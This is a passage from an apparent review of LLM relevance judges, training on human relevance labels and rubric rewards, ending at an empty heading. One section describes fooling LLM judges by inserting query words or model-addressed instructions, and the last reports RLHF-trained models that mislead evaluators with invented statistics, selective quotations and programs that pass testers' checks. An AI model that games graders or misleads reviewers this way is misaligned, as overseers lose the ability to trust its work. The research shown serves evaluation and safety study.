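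These results held for nDCG and for a measure based on the position of the first relevant document. The models were less reliable when the researchers scored systems by precision or recall. Eight of the 15 systems were versions of the same keyword method, so the high correlation covers less variety than the number of systems suggests. Asking the models to explain their grades before giving them made almost no difference.

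Fernandes and Pereira (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*, found much the same with Jev, a cheap model that returns structured decisions instead of text. On two collections that experts had judged, Jev matched the expert's grade exactly 55% and 65% of the time, but the tau between its ranking of systems and the experts' was between 0.90 and 0.93.

### Close contests between good systems

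A high tau can come mostly from pairs of systems that are easy to tell apart. Clarke and Dietz reanalysed the UMBRELA results and found that tau fell from 0.89 for all 75 systems to 0.51 for the 20 that people had ranked highest. Human judgments and UMBRELA's grades ordered about a quarter of the pairs among those 20 differently. The top system by UMBRELA's grades was fifth by human judgment, and the system people ranked first was sixth by UMBRELA's grades.

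Some of this drop would happen with any two assessors, because systems with similar scores easily swap ranks. People had also judged only 27 queries, so chance may have played a large part, as Clarke and Dietz acknowledge. To know how much of the drop the model caused, we would need a second group of people to rank the same 20 systems. But researchers usually want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones, and a tau of 0.51 is too low to show that.

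Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2024), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, also found that LLM judgments ranked the top systems unfairly and produced many false positives, meaning statistically significant differences between systems that human judgments didn't support. Consistent bias could cause these false positives. A significance test checks whether one system's lead recurs from query to query, and a model that always favours the same kind of document will give a recurring lead to systems that retrieve more of that kind.

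### When the judge resembles the system

A search system can do the same task as an LLM assessor by using a language model to grade documents, then sorting them by grade. If it uses the assessor's model, it can score perfectly by giving the same grades, mistakes included, while a system that is right about every document will lose points wherever the assessor is wrong. Soboroff (2025), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, objects to LLM assessors for this reason, since no system can be measured as better than the model that made the judgments.

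Clarke's own team built the list mentioned earlier, which ranked far higher with an LLM as judge than with human judges. They pooled the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary searches and had GPT-4o grade and compare them. Their prompt differed from UMBRELA's, so keeping the official prompt secret would not have stopped them.

Developers can cause the same problem without trying to cheat. Clarke and Dietz simulated what would happen if every team used UMBRELA to reorder its results before submitting them. Reordering also improved the results by human judgment, so teams would have a good reason to do it. But when UMBRELA then scored the reordered results, the agreement between its ranking of the top 60 systems and people's ranking fell from a tau of 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top five systems, tau was −0.40, meaning seven of the ten pairs were in opposite orders. Twelve systems scored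 above 0.95 by UMBRELA's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 by people's.

This simulation is an extreme case because it used the same grades to order the documents and to score them. Reordering also made the systems more alike, so some of the disagreement about how they rank would have arisen with human assessors too, but the inflated scores are harder to discount.

Using related models to rank documents and to judge their relevance may be enough to cause some bias. Clarke and Dietz cite work by Balog and colleagues, who found that LLM judges clearly favour search systems that use an LLM to rank documents, but found no general preference for LLM-written text. The bias may therefore arise because the two models assess relevance in similar ways, rather than because the judge favours text written by a model.

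### Inflated grades

LLM assessors often give higher grades than people do. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on TREC passages. On yes-or-no judgments, in 19% to 45% of all cases the models accepted a passage that people had rejected, and they made the opposite error in 2% to 11%. With four grades, they graded too high in 45% to 67% of cases. Most of these errors were small, such as calling an irrelevant passage "related".

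The models' confidence did not help identify their errors. Yu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to the grade it chose. For yes-or-no verdicts, it averaged more than 95% whether the verdict was right or wrong.

Asking a model which of two passages was more relevant worked better when it chose the same passage in both orders of presentation. It was then right 85% to 93% of the time. But in 24% to 45% of pairs, its choice changed when the passages were swapped, and in about three-quarters of those pairs it was more than 95% confident both times.

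Stronger models also inflate grades. In the Brazilian legal study, 360 pairs received a grade of irrelevant from every auditor who judged them. GPT-5 mini gave about half of those pairs a higher grade, and DeepSeek V3.2 did the same for about a quarter. Disagreement among the auditors can't explain these errors.

AI models aren't always simply more lenient than human assessors. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's grades with those of TREC's assessors on the 2024 track. GPT-4o called 21% of passages irrelevant, compared with the assessors' 37%, but it also gave fewer passages the two highest grades, 22% compared with 32%. It called most passages "related", so it would look more lenient than the assessors if "related" counted as relevant, and stricter if it didn't.

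#### Fooling the judge

Some features of a document can raise its grade without making it more useful. Alaofi and colleagues found in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) that adding either the query's words or instructions addressed to the model could make models label an irrelevant passage relevant. The paper's subtitle, "best café near me; this paper is perfectly relevant", demonstrates both tricks.

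Yu and colleagues also found that shortening a passage while keeping its meaning consistently lowered the grade models gave it, and that expanding passages with grades near the bottom raised their grades. They also inserted single sentences into irrelevant passages. For the query "do goldfish grow", one inserted sentence used "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of word grouping and gave no information about fish. Their experiments showed that such surface features can strongly affect the grade.

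A long document full of the right words can also fool a person. But the same model, with the same prompt, may judge thousands of documents, so anyone who finds a trick that works can keep using it.

### Writing out what the searcher wants

LLM assessors often receive only a query, while TREC has traditionally given people a description and a narrative as well. For *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) had language models write the missing descriptions and narratives. Four open models then judged documents with and without them. The table gives the results for two Deep Learning collections. Agreement is how much the four models agreed with each other, measured by a version of kappa for more than two assessors.

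| What the models saw | Agreement, 2019 | Called relevant, 2019 | Agreement, 2020 | Called relevant, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 0.39 | 71% | 0.43 | 63% |
| Query, description and narrative | 0.43 | 60% | 0.49 | 51% |
| Human assessors' verdicts | – | 44% | – | 32% |

With the additional text, the models agreed more with each other and accepted fewer documents, though still far more than people did.

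Whether they also agreed more with people depended on what the narrative was based on. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, kappa with the human assessors on the 2019 collection was 0.41 with the query alone, 0.37 with a narrative written only from the query, and 0.46 when the model that wrote the narrative also saw one relevant and one irrelevant document. On the 2020 collection, the values were 0.39, 0.40 and 0.45. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the examples, which show how people had interpreted the query. A model that has only the query must guess what the searcher wanted, so the narrative it writes may be wrong.

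Human-written narratives helped much more. On an older TREC collection that includes them, kappa was 0.56 with the human-written narratives, 0.31 with narratives a model wrote from the query, and at most 0.44 when the model also saw examples.

Narratives may also partly explain why some studies find models too strict. Thomas and colleagues used TREC questions that come with narratives, and their model rejected more documents than the assessors did. Yu and colleagues' collections had only queries. But the samples also differed in how many relevant documents they contained, so this comparison is only suggestive.

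### Pointing to the relevant passage

An assessor can correctly judge a document relevant but base that judgment on irrelevant text in it. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) tested for this in *LLMs as Assessors*, using collections from INEX, a series of search evaluations. In these collections, people had highlighted all the relevant text, and only the relevant text, in Wikipedia articles. The collections had 68 questions from 2009, with 4,858 relevant articles, and 52 from 2010, with 5,471.

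The researchers first asked three models whether whole articles were relevant. The prompt included the question, its description and its narrative. The irrelevant articles in the table are ones that search systems had ranked highly. Each cell gives the percentage for 2009, then for 2010.

| Model | Relevant articles accepted | Irrelevant articles accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90%, 94% | 70%, 70% |
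| GPT-4.1 mini | 61%, 72% | 22%, 20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57%, 64% | 19%, 17% |

Llama accepted nearly every article. The two OpenAI models were much better at rejecting irrelevant articles but missed 28% to 43% of the relevant ones. A reviewer who used GPT-4o mini to list what an AI should have considered would therefore miss many relevant items.

For the main experiment, Saha and colleagues gave the models only articles that people had judged relevant and asked them to copy out the relevant parts. The procedure had four steps:

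1. Show the model six worked examples, each with a question, a narrative, an article and the text that a person had highlighted.
2. Give it a new question and article, and ask for the relevant text.
3. Match its output to the article, so that any invented or reworded text can be found.
4. Count the characters that it shares with the person's highlighting, and calculate precision and recall from them.

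The models mostly copied accurately, so invented text was not the main problem. Depending on the examples in the prompt, GPT-4.1 mini copied 67% to 84% of the text that people had highlighted (its recall), and 53% to 62% of what it copied was highlighted text (its precision). Llama's recall was 60% to 71% and its precision 46% to 56%. With one set of examples, Llama copied more than half of the article in 81% of the 2009 cases and 70% of the 2010 cases. Copying that much can raise recall, since a model that copied the whole article would score 100%.

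Both models were less precise when the relevant information was scattered across an article. With one set of examples, GPT-4.1 mini had a precision of 62% on articles from 2009 with a single relevant passage and 50% on those with several separate passages. For Llama, the figures were 55% and 47%.

Precision was also lower when only a small part of a long article was relevant. Part of this drop is expected by chance, because text copied at random from an article that is 5% relevant has a precision of about 5%, compared with about 80% for an article that is 80% relevant. But low precision is still a practical problem. The asthma patient's pCO2 is a few characters in a chart, and a model that copies out half of the chart hasn't shown that it can identify the line that matters.

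The researchers then selected the articles on which neither model had achieved more than 20% precision with any set of examples. GPT-4o mini averaged 15% to 25% on these, compared with less than 8% for the other two. This comparison favours GPT-4o mini, because the researchers chose articles on which the other two had done poorly. Using examples in which only a small share of the article was relevant raised GPT-4o mini's precision to 34% for 2009 and 29% for 2010. GPT-4.1 mini also replied that a relevant article contained no relevant information in up to 7% of the 2009 cases.

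These results show that a model and a person can accept the same article but point to different text in it. It is unclear how much of the difference is due to model error, because little is known about how well two people would have agreed on what to highlight. The model's passages also came from a separate prompt, so they may not be what led it to accept the article.

### Why agreement among models isn't enough

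Fröbe and colleagues (2025) found that LLM assessors often agree more with each other than with people, as Mohtadi and Demartini report. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) reports the same pattern when models and people graded academic writing by graduate students using English as a second language.

An assessor is consistent if it gives the same verdict on the same document each time, or the same verdict as other assessors. Its verdicts are valid if they measure what they are meant to, in this case whether the document helps the person who asked. Agreement between models is evidence of consistency, but is evidence of validity only if the models would make different mistakes.

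Suppose three models each misjudge 20% of documents in a yes-or-no task. If their errors are independent, any two agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of documents, and a majority vote is wrong only about 10% of the time. If they all make the same errors, they agree on every document, but the vote is wrong 20% of the time, about twice as often as when they agreed less.

A more favourable explanation for what Fröbe and colleagues found is that models might agree with each other because they are right, while people disagree with them because of random slips. If so, two people should agree with each other less than either does with a model, because both people make slips.

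The evidence is mixed. In the writing study, people almost always agreed more with each other than with the models. The Brazilian legal study had a similar result. Kappa was 0.73 for the two auditors who agreed most and 0.55 for one of the pairs that agreed least, but no higher than 0.53 between the models and people. The people in these studies seem to have shared some understanding of the task that the models lacked. For the auditors, it may have come from knowing their own institution or from the briefing they all attended.

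Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, found the opposite on the narrower question of whether a cited passage supports a sentence. In the cases they examined where GPT-4o and a human judge disagreed, a second person agreed more with GPT-4o. Models may be better judges when the answer depends mostly on the given text than when it depends on what somebody wanted to know.

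Mohtadi and Demartini grouped query-document pairs by meaning and found that the models' disagreements with people were concentrated in certain groups. Models and people disagreed most often on queries that asked for a definition, concerned policy or were ambiguous. Errors like these don't cancel out when a system handles many queries of the same kind.

### What a human sample can calibrate

If people judge a random sample of the same documents, researchers can estimate how often the LLM assessor is wrong and correct its totals. Let *a* be the share of irrelevant documents that it accepts, *b* the share of relevant documents that it rejects, and *q* the share of all documents that it accepts. The true share of relevant documents is then

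p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b)

Suppose a model accepts 60% of a system's results, and a sample judged by people shows that the model accepts 40% of irrelevant documents and rejects 10% of relevant ones. The corrected share of relevant results is (0.60 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40 − 0.10) = 40%. The model's leniency doesn't bias this figure, because we know how large it is. Estimating the rate at which the model accepts irrelevant documents to within about 5 percentage points would take roughly 370 documents that people judge irrelevant.

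The correction fails if the error rates differ between systems. For example, another system's results might also be 40% relevant, but chosen by the same model that the assessor uses. Because that model has already selected the irrelevant results, the assessor accepts 60% of them instead of 40%. It accepts 72% of the results overall, and the formula gives 64% instead of the true 40%. To avoid this, people need to judge a separate sample from each system, including each new version.

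A sample is also a poor way to find rare failures, such as a document with text that fools the model, and it doesn't show which individual verdicts are wrong.

The people who judge the sample shouldn't see the model's grades first. Fernandes, Castro and colleagues describe an earlier legal collection in which an expert reviewed an LLM's grades and agreed with all of them. The grades may have been excellent, but the researchers who built the collection warned that people tend to agree with a label they are shown unless it is obviously wrong.

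Even a blind sample calibrates the model only to the people who judged the sample. A different assessor would produce different estimates of *a* and *b*. If all the assessors misunderstand what the searcher needs, the model's corrected totals will reflect that misunderstanding.

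## Can a model be trained on human judgments of relevance?

Developers have trained search software on people's relevance judgments since the 1960s. They later did the same with programs that sort legal documents and with classifiers meant to rely on particular words or parts of an image. They now use similar judgments to reward language models. Training often works even when many of the judgments are wrong, but some errors that hardly affect a comparison between systems seriously harm training.

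### Relevance feedback

People often can't describe what they are looking for but recognise it when they see it. Relevance feedback, introduced in the mid-1960s, makes use of this. The searcher marks some of the first results as relevant or not relevant, and the program changes the query to resemble the relevant ones. *Improving Retrieval Performance by Relevance Feedback* (Salton and Buckley, 1990) compared 12 versions of the method.

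The program represents each query and document as a list of weights, one for each term. Rocchio's formula, the best-known version, is

new query = old query + β × (average of relevant documents) − γ × (average of non-relevant documents)

The formula worked best with β = 0.75 and γ = 0.25, so the relevant documents counted three times as much as the others.

Salton and Buckley illustrate the idea with two terms, "retrieval" and "information". The query "retrieval of information" has the weights (0.7, 0.3), a document on information science has (0.2, 0.8) and one on retrieval systems has (0.9, 0.1). To score a document, the program multiplies each of its weights by the query's weight for the same term and adds up the results. The document on retrieval systems scores 0.66 and the one on information science 0.38. Suppose the searcher marks the information science document as relevant and the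 other as not relevant. The new query is

(0.7, 0.3) + 0.75 × (0.2, 0.8) − 0.25 × (0.9, 0.1) = (0.625, 0.875)

The information science document now scores 0.83 and the other 0.65. The change also affects documents nobody has judged. One with weights (0.3, 0.7) rises from 0.42 to 0.80 and overtakes one with weights (0.8, 0.2), which rises only from 0.62 to 0.68.

In the experiments, the program received judgments of the top 15 results for each query. Salton and Buckley removed those 15 documents before scoring the new search, because finding them again would not help the user. On five collections, one round of the best method raised precision by an average of 87%, with a range of 47% to 160%. That method added up the relevant documents without averaging them and subtracted only the highest-ranked non-relevant one. Collections with short queries tended to gain most, presumably because a short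 query leaves more for the judgments to add.

Results with real searchers were more modest. Saracevic describes a study by Koenemann and Belkin (1996), in which 64 undergraduates searched at least 10% better with relevance feedback and preferred having it. But when Jansen and colleagues (2000) examined 51,423 queries on the search engine Excite, only 5% of them used relevance feedback.

### Search models and missing labels

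Relevance feedback adjusts one query for one person. Newer search models learn from the judgments of many people on many questions, and then apply what they have learned to new questions. Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *RocketQA*, trained a model that converts questions and passages into lists of numbers and scores each passage by how well its numbers match the question's. For each question, training reduces the loss

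−log [ e^(s⁺) / (e^(s⁺) + Σ e^(s⁻)) ]

where s⁺ is the score of a passage that someone labelled relevant, and the sum covers the scores s⁻ of passages the developers treat as irrelevant, known as negatives. The loss falls when the relevant passage's score rises or the negatives' scores fall.

Random passages make poor negatives because the model soon learns to reject them and then learns nothing more from them. Developers therefore add "hard negatives", which are passages that a search ranks highly but nobody has labelled relevant. Many of these are in fact relevant. MS MARCO, a widely used training collection, has 8.8 million passages but an average of only 1.1 labelled as relevant per question. Qu and colleagues checked the top-ranked unlabelled passages for 100 questions and found that about 70% were relevant. One question asked for the name of the test for a ruptured Achilles tendon.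 The labelled passage and the top-ranked unlabelled passage both name the Thompson test, but the model would have learned to reject the unlabelled one.

The loss function makes such false negatives especially harmful. Training pushes down each negative's score in proportion to its share of the sum in the denominator. Suppose the labelled passage scores 5, an equally good unlabelled passage also scores 5, and a random passage scores 0. The unlabelled passage's share is about 50% and the random passage's is 0.3%, so training pushes down the unlabelled passage's score, which it should raise, almost 150 times as hard as the random passage's.

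Qu and colleagues measured the effect with the reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the highest-ranked relevant passage is first, 1/2 if it is second, and so on, or 0 if it is below tenth. The table gives averages, multiplied by 100.

| Negatives used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Passages labelled relevant to other questions | 33.32 |
| With hard negatives added | 26.03 |
| With hard negatives added after filtering | 36.38 |

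Adding hard negatives without checking them made the model much worse. To filter them, the researchers used a slower, more accurate model that reads the question and passage together, and kept only the passages it confidently rejected. This second model had learned from the same incomplete labels, but its negatives were drawn at random from the top 1,000 results, where false negatives should be less common than at the very top.

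Missing labels usually do less harm in comparing search systems than in training them, because every system in a comparison loses about the same amount. In training, the developer uses highly ranked passages that have no label as examples of irrelevant text, but these are the unlabeled passages most likely to be relevant. *ARHN* (2026) still describes such false negatives as a persistent source of noise in training search models.

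Labels from a language model can help even when they are far from perfect. *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to look for false negatives, which are relevant passages labelled as irrelevant, in seven training collections, and GPT-4o to check what it found. In MS MARCO, 326,301 of the 485,823 training examples, or 67%, had at least one false negative (the paper's text puts the share at 56%). The researchers then trained the same search model on different versions of the data and measured its nDCG@10 on 16 collections. The average score was 0.508 with the original data, 0.506 with the affected examples removed, 0.511 with only the false negatives removed, and 0.515 with the false negatives relabelled as relevant. On the seven collections least like the training data, relabelling raised the score from 0.425 to 0.445.

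On 670 pairs, the agreement between GPT-4o's labels and those of three human assessors had a kappa of only 0.39. Some of GPT-4o's corrections were plainly wrong. One question asked whether *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur* was a food magazine, and GPT-4o relabelled a passage about *Food & Wine* as relevant. But the original data counted every unlabelled passage as irrelevant, so a judge could make many mistakes and still improve the data.

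### Predictive coding in legal review

In predictive coding, lawyers reviewing documents judge only a small share of them, and a classifier learns from those judgments to estimate how likely each remaining document is to be relevant. In active learning, the program also chooses which documents the lawyers judge next.

A team from the University of Waterloo used active learning in TREC's 2009 exercise on mock lawsuits. The collection contained 836,165 emails and attachments from the energy company Enron. For four requests, the team worked as follows:

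1. They searched by hand and judged about 12,500 documents, at about 22 seconds each.
2. They used these judgments to train a program originally built to filter spam.
3. They read unjudged documents in order, starting with those the program thought most likely to be relevant. They judged about 50,000 this way, at about three seconds each.
4. They used the judgments to estimate how many relevant documents remained at each score and decide how many documents to submit.

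The reading took about 118 hours. Team members read between 0.5% and 4.1% of the collection, depending on the request, including every document they submitted. The organisers also had law students and professional reviewers judge samples of the collection without this software. The table shows how both scored against TREC's final answer key, which includes the decisions on appeals.

| Request | Recall, Waterloo | Recall, manual | Precision, Waterloo | Precision, manual |
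|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity transactions | 78% | 76% | 91% | 5% |
| Transactions under an accounting rule | 67% | 80% | 88% | 27% |
| Financial forecasts | 87% | 25% | 69% | 13% |
| Fantasy football | 76% | 79% | 91% | 89% |

The Waterloo team was much more precise than manual review on three of the requests, but its recall was clearly better on only one. Manual review had low precision, but almost all the documents were irrelevant, so wrongly accepting even a small share of them would lower precision a lot.

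The conditions also favoured Waterloo. Its members could ask the senior lawyer who decided appeals what counted as relevant, while the manual reviewers had only written guidelines to go by and could not appeal. A member of the Waterloo team also helped make the comparison.

Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot had found a smaller difference in a real case, using the documents handed over to the US Department of Justice as the answer key. Two software-assisted reviews found 46% and 53% of those documents, about the same as the 49% and 53% that two manual teams found. Precision was 27% and 30% with software, compared with 20% and 18% without it. Together, the two comparisons suggest that a classifier trained on a few thousand judgments can find about as many relevant documents as people who read everything, with fewer false positives.

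#### When the wrong person does the training

A junior lawyer might label the training documents even though a senior lawyer or a court will decide what was relevant. In *Assessor disagreement and text classifier accuracy* (2013), Webber and Pickens trained classifiers on one assessor's judgments and scored them against those of a second assessor, whose judgments were treated as correct. The classifiers' yes-or-no decisions were significantly worse than those of classifiers trained on the second assessor's own judgments.

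Their rankings were less affected. To find the same number of relevant documents, a reader would have to read 25% further down the list on average, for example 10,000 documents instead of 8,000. One likely reason is that some assessors are just stricter or more lenient than others. A classifier trained by a lenient assessor accepts too many documents, but it can still rank the best ones first. If the same holds for medical records, a model trained on one doctor's judgments would be safer for deciding what another doctor should read first than for deciding what to leave out.

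With active learning, the classifier can also influence the judgments it learns from. Roegiest and Cormack, in *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, had people judge the same documents mixed in with different sets of other documents. People judged 54% of them relevant when the other documents were a random selection or ones the classifier was uncertain about, but only 42% when the others were ones it rated most likely to be relevant. Perhaps a borderline document seems less relevant beside clearly relevant ones. A classifier that shows people the likeliest documents first may therefore receive stricter labels than one that shows them a mixture.

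### Training a model to rely on what people marked

A label specifies the right answer but not which information should lead to it. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to be readmitted. Such patients are actually at greater risk, but the hospitals had given them better care. Training on more records from the same hospitals would not have corrected the error, because those records would have shown the same pattern.

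One remedy is to have people mark the information that justifies each answer, called a rationale, and train the model to rely on it. Ross and colleagues had the experimenter mark the opposite, the parts of the input that should not matter. For one training example, their loss is

L = −log ŷ_correct + λ₁ Σ_d [A_d × ∂(Σ_k log ŷ_k)/∂x_d]² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

The first term is small when ŷ_correct, the probability the model gives the correct answer, is high. In the second, x_d is one part of the input, such as the brightness of a pixel, and A_d is 1 if someone has marked that part as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the log probabilities of the possible answers, k, change when that part changes slightly, so this term penalizes the model for being sensitive to anything marked irrelevant. The last term penalizes large model weights, θ. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two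 penalties.

The researchers penalised reliance on irrelevant parts instead of rewarding reliance on relevant ones because even a relevant part may have a small derivative. When a model is already sure of its answer, a tiny change in the evidence barely changes its output.

The researchers tested the method on images of handwritten digits. They added a small grey square to one corner of each image. Its shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary model got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images, because it had learned to use the square. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as for a model that had never seen the squares.

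People may need to mark only a few examples. In another experiment, a model could classify simple coloured images correctly using either of two rules. It always learned the rule about the corners until the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant. Marking 50 images, or 0.2% of the collection, was enough to make it switch to the other rule, as long as every round of training included some of the marked images.

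In these tests, though, the experimenters had planted the misleading information or knew where it was. A reviewer who marks a patient's chart has to work out which information is irrelevant, and may be wrong.

#### When human marks are incomplete

Studies in which people mark words in real texts have had mixed results. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, write that learning from rationales "has proven elusive in practice". According to *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025), some studies improved accuracy by 0.4% to 3% or reduced gender bias in hate speech detection. A study that used records of readers' eye movements found mostly no improvement.

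The words people mark as relevant may not contain enough information to reach the answer. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) tested this by giving a model only the marked words. This worked well for checking factual claims, answering reading questions and telling whether a full film review was positive, but poorly for judging single sentences from film reviews and detecting personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions. The poor result on personal attacks may be partly because harmless comments contain no attack to mark.

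A model that learns to ignore everything outside the text people mark as relevant will lose useful information. Carton and colleagues found that matching people's marks as closely as possible isn't necessarily the best way to improve a model's answers. Accuracy on reading questions rose by 3% when they accounted for the marks' shortcomings. Likewise, *REFER* (2023) reports that a model did worse at its task as researchers trained it on more human marks.

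It is also hard to tell whether the training changed what the model relies on. Developers use one attribution method to train the model to match people's marks, and the match can improve on that method without improving on others. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) checked with other methods in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* and concluded that earlier work had overstated how much the training changes what classifiers rely on. Classifiers trained this way often perform better on unfamiliar kinds of text, but apparently not because they rely more on the marked words. A developer who saw only the better performance could easily misjudge what the model had learned to consider.

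### Rewarding language models for what they consider

Marking individual words is less practical when a language model writes a long answer of its own. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of separate criteria for a good answer, and use it as a reward in training. Here is an invented rubric for the asthma patient:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Sends the patient to the emergency department | 8 |
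| Treats the raised pCO2 and low peak flow together as a warning | 5 |
| Notes that the rescue inhaler helped only partly | 2 |
| Treats speaking in full sentences as proof that the attack is mild | −5 |

The reward is an answer's points divided by the total available from the positive criteria. An answer that sends the patient to hospital and mentions the inhaler, but ignores the pCO2, gets 10/15, or 0.67. One that recognises both warning signs but recommends waiting because the patient can speak in full sentences gets (5 + 2 − 5)/15, or 0.13. In a common form of training, the model writes several answers to the same question, another model scores them against the rubric, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

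The number of points given for each part of an answer affects what the model learns. With 2 points for sending the patient to hospital and 11 for discussing the measurements, a model could earn most of the reward by discussing the right facts while giving the wrong advice.

A rubric replaces one broad question, whether an answer considered the right information, with several narrower ones that people agree on more. But whoever writes the rubric still has to decide what belongs on it, and the model gets no reward for considering anything they leave out.

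OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) contains rubrics for 5,000 health conversations, with 48,562 different criteria from 262 physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a language model marks responses against the criteria. OpenAI compared the model's marking with physicians' on some of the criteria and found that the model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. This supports using the model to mark responses, but it doesn't show that the physicians thought of everything that mattered.

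Rubrics like those *HealthBench* uses to test models can also be used to reward them in training. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model this way on medical questions. It scored up to about 30% higher on *HealthBench* than when it was trained on single overall grades from a language model. The test may have favoured the rubric-trained model, because *HealthBench* also marks answers with rubrics. Language models wrote the training rubrics with the help of reference answers, so the experiment is better evidence for training on rubrics than for training on human judgments of relevance.

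#### Rewards for finding evidence

Developers can also reward a model that searches for information, often called a search agent, for finding the right documents. A simple reward is

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + α × (share of the listed evidence that the agent found)

The number α sets how much the evidence counts. With α = 0.5, an agent that finds one of two listed passages and answers correctly gets a reward of 1.25. An agent that finds both but answers wrongly gets 0.5, so training still rewards its useful search.

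This reward has the same weakness as the labels in MS MARCO. Suppose the agent finds one listed passage and an unlisted one that states the missing fact in different words. It has all the evidence it needs but gets only half of the evidence reward. Training would then favour finding the listed passage over finding the fact.

How often this happens depends on the questions. Thakur and colleagues found false negatives in 67% of the examples from MS MARCO but in only 6% of those from HotpotQA, whose questions usually require facts from two particular Wikipedia articles. They checked only about 20 to 25 highly ranked passages per question, so both figures may be too low. Still, basing a reward on a list of evidence seems much safer when a question has a precise answer that few documents contain.

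The benefit so far seems modest. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with misleading text, rewarding a small model for identifying helpful information added only a little to the gain from rewarding correct answers.

### What the successful cases have in common

Training has worked best when the people judging relevance knew what the information was for. In relevance feedback, people judge documents for their own searches, and the Waterloo team could consult the lawyer whose definition of relevance counted. When a question is vague, a model may have nothing useful to learn. Thakur and colleagues discarded training examples with more than seven false negatives because their questions, such as "what color is amber urine?", were probably ambiguous.

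Most methods also need many judgments, so that occasional mistakes matter less, just as they matter less when researchers compare systems by averaging over many documents. The number needed depends on how much the model has to learn. Fifteen judgments can improve a single query, while the Waterloo classifier learned from thousands of judgments for each request. A reviewer who checks a few answers a week would provide enough judgments to adjust a search, but probably not enough to teach a model which facts matter in medicine.

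Having many judgments doesn't help if training concentrates on the wrong ones. MS MARCO has half a million questions, yet training on hard negatives made the search model worse until the researchers removed the passages that were actually relevant. Those errors were in the data before training began, so researchers could look for them. But a language model trained with a reward keeps producing new answers, and if the grader wrongly approves one kind of answer, training will make that kind more common.

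## What happens when a model is trained to look as if it considered the right information?

Reviewers' errors do little harm to a comparison between two systems if they make the same errors about both. Training breaks that condition because a model learns to produce whatever reviewers approve, so their errors are no longer independent of its answers.

### Approval can rise without any improvement

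Suppose that 60 of every 100 answers are sound, meaning they rest on the right information. Reviewers approve all 60, but they also wrongly approve 10 of the other 40. They approve 70 answers, 86% of which are sound. Now suppose training makes the unsound answers more convincing and changes nothing else, so that reviewers approve 30 of those 40. They now approve 90 answers, but only 67% of them are sound.

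Training can cause more unsound answers to pass review, even if reviewers are no more careless than before, by making more of those answers look thorough. Suppose reviewers pass 10% of the unsound answers that look thin and 90% of those that look thorough. If 19% of unsound answers look thorough, about a quarter of all unsound answers pass. If training raises that share to 81%, about three quarters pass.

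A developer who relied on the reviewers' error rate from before training would overestimate how many answers are sound. If reviewers still passed only a quarter of unsound answers, an approval rate of 90% would mean that 87% of all answers were sound, but the true figure is still 60%. Measuring the error rate again after training would help only if someone harder to fool than the original reviewers judged the sample.

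Real training usually improves some answers as well, so the practical question is how much of a rise in approval comes from better answers and how much from answers that are only more convincing.

### A test with human evaluators

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgments of a model's answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgments. They then train the original model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the first systematic study of whether this training unintentionally teaches models to mislead people.

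In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students. They had three minutes to judge a reading answer, with the passage available, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases. They judged the model's work from before and after training on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version had produced it.

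Training barely changed how often the model was correct, but evaluators approved its work more often. The last two columns of the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
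| Reading, reward model trained on general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first of these setups, the evaluators' verdicts were wrong 42.9% of the time before the model was trained and 58.5% afterward. They were choosing between two answers, so after the training they did worse than random guessing would have. They were still trying. Readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

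After training, the model was better at presenting evidence. It had invented evidence before training too, but evaluators found the later inventions more convincing. In one answer about open-access journals, it made up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. It also quoted real fragments of a passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so checking that the quotations were genuine would have reassured a reader. Some of its incorrect programs passed every test that an evaluator wrote.

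#### Problems with the experiment

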